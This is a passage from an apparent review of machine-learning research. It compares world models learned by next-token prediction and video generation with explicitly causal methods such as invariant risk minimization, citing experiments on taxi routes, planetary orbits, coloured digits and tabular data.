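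*CausalNTP* (2026) uses synthetic data to study the effect of the order of variables in training sequences. A known causal model generates each sequence, which lists noisy values of some of the model's variables, either with causes before their effects or in another order. The paper shows by proof and experiment that choosing the order is not enough for ordinary next-token training to produce a network that predicts from causes, and that either choice hurts performance when the network is used with a different order from the one it was trained on.

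Its remedy is to train the network to make the same predictions when a sequence is reordered as it makes when the sequence is in causal order. In theory, the simplest network that does this predicts each variable from its direct causes alone. But the method needs training sequences in causal order, so someone has to know which variables are causes and which are effects before training begins.

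## Testing whether learned regularities hold in new situations

A network can predict well without computing effects from their causes, so its accuracy on familiar data doesn't show which rule it has learned. Suppose a planet circles its sun at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1. An astronomer can forecast the planet's position by fitting a curve to its past positions and extending it, roughly as Kepler did, or by calculating from moment to moment how the sun's pull changes its motion, as Newton did. The two forecasts agree as long as nothing disturbs the planet. But if a collision speeds the planet up by 10%, the old curve still gives a distance of 1, while the calculation from the sun's pull gives an orbit that reaches 1.53.

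To find out whether a network follows the true rule or a convenient regularity, researchers need to test it in situations where the two lead to different predictions. They have looked for such situations in taxi routes, planetary orbits and videos.

### Directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and the turns between them as compass directions. The networks learned to predict the next turn without a map. One was trained on shortest routes based on records of real taxi rides. Its top prediction for the next turn was almost always legal, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible.

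However, making legal turns is weak evidence that a network has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Their stricter test compares the continuations a network allows after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same turns are legal after either route, so a network that tracks the taxi's location should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50.

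They also drew a map from routes that the random-walk network generated. It had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the network's map.

They then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice of turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The size of the training set implies about 38 turns per route, so a 1% chance at each turn puts a detour into about a third of the routes. The share of valid routes also fell by a third, so very few routes with even one detour can have remained valid. The random-walk network did far better, with 51%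 of its routes valid when each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced, because its training routes already contained many inefficient turns like these detours.

### A lost driver with a good map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and came to a different conclusion about its map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Linear probes also identified the destination of 89.2% of legal moves from intersections not used to fit them.

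To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers changed the encoded position to a different intersection one move from the destination, and checked whether the network chose the move that would reach the destination from there. It did so in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections and none when they made no edit. The network therefore has a good map and uses it to choose its moves.

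The network has trouble keeping track of its position because its encodings of thousands of intersections overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at a different intersection. Such states make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the states in the test that produced the impossible map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In their version of the detour test, success rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so the weak signal explains some of those failures but not most of them.

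This corrects the earlier conclusion about what the random-walk network encodes, but not the one about how it navigates. The earlier conclusion still holds for the networks trained on shortest routes. The same methods reached the 90% standard for only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on exact shortest routes, and for 17.1% in one trained on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths.

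The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference. The set with random changes had about ten times as many routes as the set of exact shortest routes, and the network trained on it was much larger, but that network's map was hardly better. The random-walk set was only three times larger than the set with random changes. Its turns, unlike those in the other two sets, do not depend on where a sensible driver would go, much as a seller who hands out shorts at random breaks the link between shorts and sunshine. The network did learn a map from prediction alone, as supporters of scaling can point out, but records of ordinary taxi rides contain few turns of this kind, however many rides they cover.

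The training objective also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, which encourages it to summarise the past in one place. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of equal size, this training raised the share of correctly identified streets from 81.9% to 94.8%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once also improves consistency and the ability to handle detours.

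### Orbits without gravity

A network trained to predict orbits gives a harder case, because its task after training differs from the one it learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, a solar system's future motion is determined by its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team wanted to know whether the network had organised orbits by that state.

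Their inductive-bias probe relies on the fact that a small dataset never determines how to treat new cases. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to treat those cases one way rather than another. The probe is easiest to follow for Othello, where the state is the board and different move orders can lead to the same board.

1. Label every board 0 or 1 at random, so that the label depends on the board and nothing else.
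2. Take a copy of the pretrained network and fine-tune it on 100 labelled move sequences.
3. Record which labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with new random labels, 100 times in all, starting from the same pretrained network each time.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences, some that lead to the same board and some that lead to different boards.

If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the board that $x$ leads to, the probe measures

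$$R=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),\qquad D_{\text{diff}}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

A network that always predicts 0 has a perfect $R$ but a $D_{\text{diff}}$ of zero, so both scores are needed. Even a perfect learner gives two different boards the same label half the time, because the labels are random. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 means perfect and 0 means no better than an uninformative model.

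For planets, they used simple linear functions of the state as labels because orbital states vary continuously. They compared the fine-tuned networks with an oracle, a simple learner that received the true state as input. The orbit network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. Given 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. Newton's law is $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, including $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. It recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the oracle's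 predictions.

Missing information about the planets' masses doesn't explain the network's failure on our solar system. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, so a network might be unable to learn the forces from orbits, whatever its method. For our solar system, however, the team rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removed the planet's mass from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the mass ratio, and again recovered a nonsensical law.

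### How much depends on the adaptation

The same paper gives reasons to interpret low probe scores cautiously. In Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining appeared to be useless or even harmful. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to say whether black or white had more discs, the pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Predicting random labels is unusually hard because the label of one board gives no information about the label of a similar board. A count of discs varies smoothly from board to board, as most quantities of practical interest do.

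The scores also depend on the number of examples. Increasing it from 100 to 500 raised the pretrained transformer's score for distinguishing different boards from 0.62 to 0.85, but lowered its score for treating identical boards alike from 0.70 to 0.58. A low score therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning may fail to build on what a network encodes, not that the network doesn't encode the board. Edits to an Othello network had already shown that its encoded board controls its moves.

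Vafa and colleagues found that these networks tend to treat different boards alike if the same moves are legal on both. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping of Manhattan's intersections, but in a network that also told individual intersections apart. A network can therefore group situations by what is possible next and still encode finer differences.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure on orbits to the way the network received its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with unrelated codes even for neighbouring bins. After training, a linear readout recovered the bins' positions with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on their square.

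Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from accumulating. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force. The network with the longer history made better forecasts, so selecting models by prediction error here would have favored the network that best encoded Kepler's ellipse over the one that best encoded Newton's force.

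These results weaken the claim that a transformer cannot represent gravity, but they give only limited support to the case for pretraining. People supplied part of the physics by restricting the network to two positions, which built in the fact that motion depends on the immediate past. Two positions were enough only because every sun in these simulations had the same mass. They give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so with suns of unknown mass, as in the original study, the network would need at least a third. The evidence also comes from probing the network's internal representations without editing them, so the network may not use the force at all.

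Another possible objection is that all these networks are tiny by current standards and have learned from a single kind of data. Vafa and colleagues addressed this with a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of mid-2025. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and the model had to fill in the rest. Most of the completed series were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and it measured whether the models would recognise an unlabelled quantity, which a model that knows Newton's law from textbooks may fail to do.

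### Generators that copy the nearest case

Video generators come closer to testing pretraining at scale, because developers train them on enormous video collections to predict how a scene continues. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) began with controlled simulations of plain two-dimensional shapes obeying laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. They trained generators of increasing size on the resulting videos.

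The generators predicted the motion perfectly within the range of the training data, and they improved with scale on new combinations of familiar properties. They failed on conditions outside the training range, and scaling did not fix this. Kang and colleagues found that the generators imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and then shape. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares should therefore be more likely to turn a blue ball into a square than to change its colour. The success with new combinations supports scaling, because many situations that seem new to us are combinations of familiar things.

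In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested eight versions of existing video generators, including OpenAI's Sora. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, uses 66 filmed scenarios, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Normally all the dominoes in a row fall, but here the duck should stop the chain. Each generator received the opening of a video, or a single frame of it, and produced the next five seconds. The team then compared where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real videos. They filmed every scenario twice and scaled the scores so that comparing the two real takes gives 100.

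The best generator, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora scored 10.0, although its videos looked so real that Gemini 1.5 Pro could identify the generated video in a pair only 55.6% of the time. Realism did not correlate significantly with the physics score across the eight versions, but eight is too few to rule out a relation.

The scores also reflect failures that have little to do with physics. Sora often cut to another shot, which the metrics penalize heavily. Some generators received only one frame, which doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling. VideoPoet scored 20.3 with one frame and 29.5 with several. All these generators date from 2024 or earlier, and Motamed and colleagues expected larger and more varied training sets to improve the results.

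### Surprise at a vanished ball

A model may know that a ball cannot vanish and still draw it badly. To separate the two abilities, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, borrowed a method from research on infants. They used pairs of videos that are identical except for one impossible event. In one video, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, while in the other it never reappears. The model under test, V-JEPA, predicts features instead of pictures, and the researchers can measure its surprise as the distance between the predicted features and the actual ones,

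$$S=\lVert \hat z-z\rVert.$$

The model passes if $S$ is larger for the impossible video than for the possible one. The researchers didn't adapt the model, so the doubts about fine-tuning don't apply, and none of the test videos came from its training data. According to *IntPhys 2* (2025), V-JEPA did so well on the original IntPhys benchmark that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between good models.

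This result supports the case for scaling. When the ball fails to appear, the video shows only an ordinary empty floor, so a model that registers surprise must have retained some information about the ball. But the true rule and the convenient regularity make the same prediction here, since nearly everything that goes behind a screen in ordinary videos comes out again. A better test would first show a hole in the floor behind the screen. The ball should then fall in and stay hidden, so its return would be the surprising event.

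*IntPhys 2* makes the task harder in a different way, by using realistic scenes with moving shadows. In some of its 1,416 videos the camera also moves, so the whole picture changes even when every object stays still. A model then has to separate the camera's movement from the objects' movement to detect when an object behaves unexpectedly.

### Generators in 2026

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) partly reconciles the two bodies of evidence. It reports that video generators' internal states indicate whether a video is physically plausible, even when the generators' own videos break the same physical laws. Earlier probes had found a good deal of geometric information in such models. In both cases, the models encode information that does not reliably control their output, so a low score for generated videos may understate what a generator encodes.

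Generators still fail on particular kinds of scenes. *LikePhys* (2025) found the lowest error rates for optical effects and the highest for fluids, with errors often above 70% for rivers. *Physion-Eval* (2026) describes convincing flames and sunsets, but also a crushed object that partly recovers its shape and a dropped plate that doesn't break. In *Apple-$\pi$* (2026), generators usually did better on scenes with a single law than on scenes where one law takes over from another, as when a falling object hits something and passes on its momentum. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the same laws apply to both.

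*Principia* (September 2026) gives examples that show the difference between following a physical law and only looking familiar. When a spring pushes two blocks of different mass apart, the heavier one should travel less far, but in one generated video both travel about the same distance. Another video correctly shows a solid cylinder rolling down faster than a hollow one. Among the multimodal language models in the same study, the overall score fell as the models grew, by 0.12 within the Gemini family and by 0.04 within the Qwen family.

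These patterns fit the finding that generators copy familiar cases, since flames and sunsets are common on the web and look much the same. They don't prove that generators copy, because a collision is harder to draw than a sunset whatever rule the generator follows.

### A fair test at scale

A fair test would have to rule out these alternative explanations together. It could be filmed on an aeroplane flying a curve that halves the apparent gravity in the cabin. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre in normal gravity and 0.64 seconds in the cabin, which is about six frames longer at 30 frames a second. The model would first receive a clip of a ball falling in the same cabin, which would give it enough information to predict the cup's fall. The predicted fall would last 0.45 seconds if the model copies familiar falls, but 0.64 seconds if it applies the law of falling to the gravity in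 the clip.

The same cabin in level flight is the control. If a generator cannot make the cup land after 0.45 seconds there either, its problem is with drawing or perception rather than with gravity. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video simply because the text described it falling, so the prompt must not mention gravity or floating. The footage must also be new, so that the generator cannot have trained on it.

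To measure the effect of scale, researchers would need to train several sizes of one model on the same videos. If the predicted landing time moves from 0.45 towards 0.64 seconds as the models grow, the models are learning the law through scale. Researchers should also report results before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on ten, a hundred and a thousand half-gravity clips, and compare them with the results of an initially untrained network trained on the same clips. If a pretrained model needs ten clips where the other network needs a thousand, it has learned something useful about falling, even if it fails before fine-tuning.

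If the model passed, that would be evidence only about gravity, not about collisions or fluids. The theorem on robust agents assumes far more than that. A failure would support causal methods only if a model with explicit causal structure, trained on the same videos, made the cup land at the right time.

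## Comparing pretrained features with explicitly causal methods

A model that copies familiar cases may still be the best one available. To find out whether a causal method would do better, researchers have to run both on the same problem, but most tests of shortcuts, geometry and physical prediction did not include a causal method.

### What has to be equal

Suppose a hospital wants to detect tumours in X-rays from a scanner it has not yet bought. It compares a pretrained network, adapted by ERM, with a causal method trained from scratch, and the pretrained network performs better. That may show only that a million extra pictures help. To test the added-value claim, the hospital could give both methods the same pretrained network. To test the prediction claim fairly, it could train both from scratch on one huge collection, but that would be very expensive.

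Causal methods usually require a label showing which hospital each X-ray came from. A fairer baseline than plain empirical risk minimization (ERM) would use these hospital labels without any causal assumptions, for instance to give each hospital equal weight. Both methods should get the same amount of computation and the same number of tuning attempts. Neither pretraining nor tuning may use X-rays from the new scanner on which the methods are tested.

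### Penalising misplaced confidence

The best-known causal competitor is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the source of the cows and camels. IRM looks for features $\Phi$ on which one final classifier $w$ is the best possible in every training environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

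where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Background colour fails this condition if it deserves more trust in one country than in another.

The problem is hard to solve directly, because every constraint contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the final classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

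Multiplying a model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 makes the model slightly more or less confident. If that would lower the loss in some environment, the model is overconfident or underconfident there, and the penalty is positive.

To test the method, the team coloured handwritten digits red or green. The model must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even a model that recognises every digit scores only 75%. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. In this dataset, the digit helps to determine the label, which in turn helps to determine the colour, so the stable cue (the digit) is a cause of the label and the unstable one (colour) is an effect.

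For a model that follows a single cue with confidence $c$, when the cue is right with frequency $p_e$, the gradient in the penalty under the logarithmic loss is

$$(c-p_e)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

A model that predicts from colour with 85% confidence, the pooled frequency, is overconfident in one training environment and underconfident in the other. A model that predicts from the digit with 75% confidence is well calibrated in both. Summed over the two environments, the loss is 0.85 for the colour model and 1.12 for the digit model, so ERM selects the colour model. The squared gradients sum to 0.015 for the colour model and zero for the digit model. Adding them to the losses with a weight of $\lambda=100$ gives totals of 2.35 and 1.12, so the penalised objective selects the digit model.

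The real networks behaved much as this calculation suggests.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM's training accuracy is above the 85% that colour alone would give, so the network had probably also memorised some of the wrong labels. IRM came within about 6 points of a network that never received the colours. ERM and IRM used the same images and the same kind of small network, but only IRM used the environment labels. According to *Fishr* (2021), the IRM settings came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,257, switched on after 190 training steps.

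"Invariant Risk Minimization" acknowledges that its method, IRM, won't outperform empirical risk minimization (ERM) on every task. The paper ends with a conversation between two students, who observe that people usually label a picture by looking at it. Because the picture then causes the label, the relation between them tends to be the same everywhere, and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. This reasoning doesn't apply to an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy, because the pathologist didn't derive the label from the X-ray.

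### Who chooses the settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, ran the comparison that did most to dampen enthusiasm for IRM. Their *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed that ran ERM, IRM and seven other methods on seven image datasets under identical conditions. They held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. On the five datasets that don't consist of handwritten digits, every method fine-tuned the same pretrained network, ResNet-50, so DomainBed is a reasonable test of the added-value claim, though with far less pretraining than today's models have.

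They chose among the 20 settings in three ways: by accuracy on held-out pictures from the training environments, on one training environment left out of training, or on pictures from the test environment. The last uses information that a real user would lack, and they do not regard it as a valid way to compare methods.

| Basis for choosing the settings | Coloured digits: ERM | Coloured digits: IRM | All seven: ERM | All seven: IRM |
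|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training pictures | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| A left-out training environment | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

(ERM does better here on the coloured digits than in the original experiment because these figures average over every choice of test environment.)

IRM has a large advantage only when somebody tunes it on the test environment. In the original experiment, a model that follows colour gets 85% on held-out pictures from the two training environments, and a model that follows the digit gets at most 75%. So even if one of the 20 IRM runs has learned to ignore colour perfectly, anyone who picks the run with the highest accuracy on these pictures will discard it. The advantage in the bottom row is still real, since ERM had the same access to the test environment and gained much less from it. But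 a user with labelled test pictures could add them to the training data instead.

On natural images, even tuning on the test environment did not give IRM an advantage over ERM. With that tuning, IRM scored 50.9% on Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures and ERM scored 52.7%. With settings chosen on held-out training pictures, IRM scored 47.9% and ERM 47.2%. Under either tuning method, no method beat ERM's average over the seven datasets by more than one point.

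Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, including 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, which mixes photographs, cartoons and sketches. They suspect that a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation were responsible, and they accept that rival methods might gain as much from the same improvements. The augmentation complicates the comparison somewhat, because it gave ERM some human knowledge about which features should not matter. They randomly changed the colours of the natural images and turned some grey, which teaches a network to rely less on colour. They made no such changes to the coloured digits, because that would have made the answer too obvious.

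Some later work addresses model selection directly. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) derives independence conditions from a causal graph and finds that choosing models by these conditions works better than choosing by validation accuracy. It reports average accuracy similar to that of other methods and the best accuracy in the worst environment, which is what causal methods are meant to improve. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most existing methods still performed about as well as ERM on WILDS, a set of benchmarks with realistic shifts. Its own causal design outperformed ERM on almost every dataset, but the scores for competing methods came from a public leaderboard and an earlier paper, so those methods may not have had the same tuning.

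### When unstable cues cancel out

IRM can also fail for reasons other than poor tuning. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed what IRM would learn from unlimited data. In the paper's model, each example has some features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment and $d_e$ features whose relation to the label varies between environments. All features are normally distributed, with means that have opposite signs in the two classes.

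Invariance tests can miss an unreliable cue, as a small example shows. Suppose a shape score averages 1 for cows and $-1$ for camels everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the amounts of grass and cloud, measured from suitable midpoints and with standard deviations of 2, average $(3,1)$ for cows in one country and $(1,3)$ in another, with the opposite signs for camels. Neither amount is a stable cue, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both countries, so no invariance test on these two countries can show that the sum is unreliable. Used alone, the sum gives the right answer 92% of the time and shape 84%. The best classifier that uses both is right 96% of the time in each country and satisfies IRM's constraint. On a coast where the averages for cows are $(-3,-1)$, this classifier is right 28% of the time, while shape alone is still right 84% of the time.

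A third country with averages of $(1,1)$ would reveal the problem, because the sum there averages 2 instead of 4. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for features that mix linearly. If there are more training environments than unstable features, IRM finds the best stable predictor. Otherwise it relies partly on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only unstable features even has a lower training loss than the best stable one. The coloured digits meet this condition, with two training environments and one unstable feature. Photographs usually don't, because they have many unstable features and few datasets come from more than a handful of environments.

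For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor scores almost perfectly on IRM's penalised objective and is nearly identical to the best stable predictor on the training data, but makes the same predictions as ERM on almost all examples from a sufficiently different environment. If the unstable correlations reverse in that environment, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem does not show that training will find this predictor, and ERM has no guarantee in these conditions either. Still, IRM was designed for test environments far from the training ones, and the theorem removes the main theoretical reason for preferring it to ERM in those environments.

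IRM has also performed poorly on other versions of the coloured digits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that IRMv1 fails most clearly when colour is the stable cue and the digit is not. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) runs the original IRM code on digits with two colours per label and finds it no better than ERM under two ways of dividing the data into environments.

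### Causes in the columns of a table

With images, a causal method first has to find the stable features. A table already lists its variables, so researchers can test more directly whether causes make better predictors. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

They sorted the columns of each table by drawing on published research. In the diabetes task, where the shift is between racial groups, they counted education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causes. They labeled obesity and diet only "arguably causal", since a diagnosis changes how people live, and they treated hypertension and heart disease as effects of diabetes. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of columns, tuning each method for 50 rounds and choosing the settings on data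 from the training environments.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were more accurate than models restricted to the causes, in both the old and new environments. Accuracy fell at least as much between environments for the models restricted to the causes. Adding effects such as heart disease to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment. Eight of the tasks had enough training environments for IRM and similar methods, but those methods typically did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal or arguably causal columns.

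For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt compared a model using 5 causes with one using 7,491 columns. A model with only five facts about a patient is unlikely to predict as well, however stable those facts are. This objection is weaker for the inclusive set of arguably causal columns, which had 1,445 columns for the same task and 6 of the 7 columns in a task about lead in children's blood. The inclusive set did better than the strict set but no better than using every column. These comparisons don't involve pretrained features, but they test a claim on which much of the case for causal methods rests, that predictors built on causes will transfer better than predictors built on everything available.

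Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks in which the causal columns did worst. Many columns assumed to be causes had the least stable relation to the outcome, including place of birth and race in the income task. Many of the other columns had a nearly constant relation to it, so leaving them out discarded reliable information. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the columns were misclassified or that unrecorded causes interfered. The theory guarantees stability only when the data include all the causes of the outcome.

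This explains the result but does little to defend the method. If careful researchers with access to the medical literature cannot pick out the stable causes, an ordinary analyst probably can't either. Nastl and Hardt say they dispute only how realistic the theory's assumptions are, and they put the burden on the theory's supporters to find real datasets where causal columns do better.

### How much a cue must change

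Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the causal predictor does win. With a single extra feature $r$, and with its weight set to 1 for simplicity, their model is

$$y=ax+s\,r+\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\varepsilon$ is noise of variance 1, and $s$ is 1 in training but may change in the test. (Read as a causal assignment, the equation would make $r$ a cause as well, but the arithmetic is the same for any feature whose relation to $y$ changes.) Let $x$ and $r$ be independent with variance 1. A regression on both features learns a weight of 1 for $r$, so its mean squared error in the test is $1+(1-s)^2$. A regression on $x$ alone has an error of $1+s^2$.

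| Strength of $r$ in the test | Both features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| $s=1$ | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $s=0.7$ | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| $s=0.5$ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $s=-1$ | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Dropping $r$ helps only if $r$ loses more than half its strength, so an unstable cue can weaken by 30% and still be well worth using. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features did better only when the shift was strong.

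This leads to a general objection that many of the benchmarks cannot show the value of discarding unstable cues. On these benchmarks, as Miller and colleagues' straight lines showed, models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher accuracy under the shift. Extra cues that improve one therefore improve the other, as $r$ does at $s=0.7$, and discarding unstable cues can only lower accuracy, even if a method identifies them perfectly. To show the value of discarding them, a benchmark needs a cue that raises ordinary accuracy but lowers accuracy under the shift, as colour does for the digits. Machlanski and colleagues refer to a similar condition, the reversal of the spurious correlation, which Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo discussed in 2024.

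The objection is correct about what these benchmarks can measure. But supporters of scaling can reply that the benchmarks are mostly real datasets, and that if cues seldom reverse in them, a method designed for reversals will seldom be useful. The strength of this reply depends on whether the datasets resemble the cases that people worry about. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz have doubts about this, because anyone who needs to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled cartoons instead of hoping that a model trained on photographs would work. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more useful test. The straight line also broke down on hospital data, so a method that could tell the good models from the bad ones would be useful there.

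Recent methods for tabular data use causal ideas more loosely. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) searches for a set of columns that keeps both the average loss and its variance across environments low, without trying to identify which ones are causes. It reports better predictions under shift than its competitors. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to construct new columns. When it moved from Californian census data to Texas and Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance, while a rival that relied on correlations did worse than the unprocessed columns in two of the three shifts. The share retained is a poor measure by itself, because a model that always gives the same answer may retain nearly all of its poor performance. *CAFE* also did three to four times better than its rivals at limiting losses under artificial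 shifts, but the researchers designed those shifts to leave the causal mechanisms intact, as the method assumes. Both papers evaluate their own methods, so an independent comparison like DomainBed would be more convincing.

### The same constraint with different tasks

IRM and the studies of tables judge a method by its predictions. A comparison can measure how well a method recovers the causal variables only where somebody knows their true values. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, used CausalVerse, a collection of synthetic images and videos that records them. They write both kinds of learning as one problem,

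$$\min\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\Omega,$$

where the task might be to reconstruct a picture or to predict the next frame, and $\Omega$ penalises features that lack some required structure. Ordinary representation learning has no such penalty or only a generic one, such as a preference for compact features. A causal method chooses $\Omega$ to match assumptions about how the hidden variables arise.

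The experiments applied one kind of causal constraint to two tasks, one using videos of a robot with 57 hidden variables and the other using images of a ball on a slope with 7. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true variable with a single learned feature and averages the correlations, while $R^2$, as researchers usually compute it, measures how well the features together predict the true variables. If a 45-degree rotation mixed lighting and distance, $R^2$ would be 1 but MCC only 0.71.

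| Task | Video: MCC | Video: $R^2$ | Images: MCC | Images: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Reconstruction | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Filling in masked parts | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

In every case, the learned representations contained most of the information about the hidden variables but mixed it badly, even with a constraint meant to separate it. Contrastive learning, which came from ordinary representation learning and underlies CLIP, gave the best results in both settings. Li and colleagues conclude that how well causal constraints work depends strongly on the task.

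The experiment supports the slightly different conclusion that the whole method's success depends on the task. The constraint was always present, so we cannot tell how much it contributed. Contrastive learning without it might score 0.10 on the videos, which would make the constraint very valuable, or 0.36, which would make it useless. Running every task with and without the constraint would measure its contribution, and adding frozen features from a large pretrained video model would also test the encoding claim. The two methods that supplied the constraint also used reconstruction by default, so reconstruction's poor results suggest that developers of causal methods have thought too little about the task.

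Li and colleagues also explain when prediction should be enough. If each hidden variable in a video depends only on earlier moments, training a model to predict the next frame encourages it to keep all of them. If variables also influence each other within a frame, as when one joint of a moving body constrains another, a feature that mixes them can predict just as well, and only added structure favours the true variables. Richens and colleagues found a similar limit for agents that plan.

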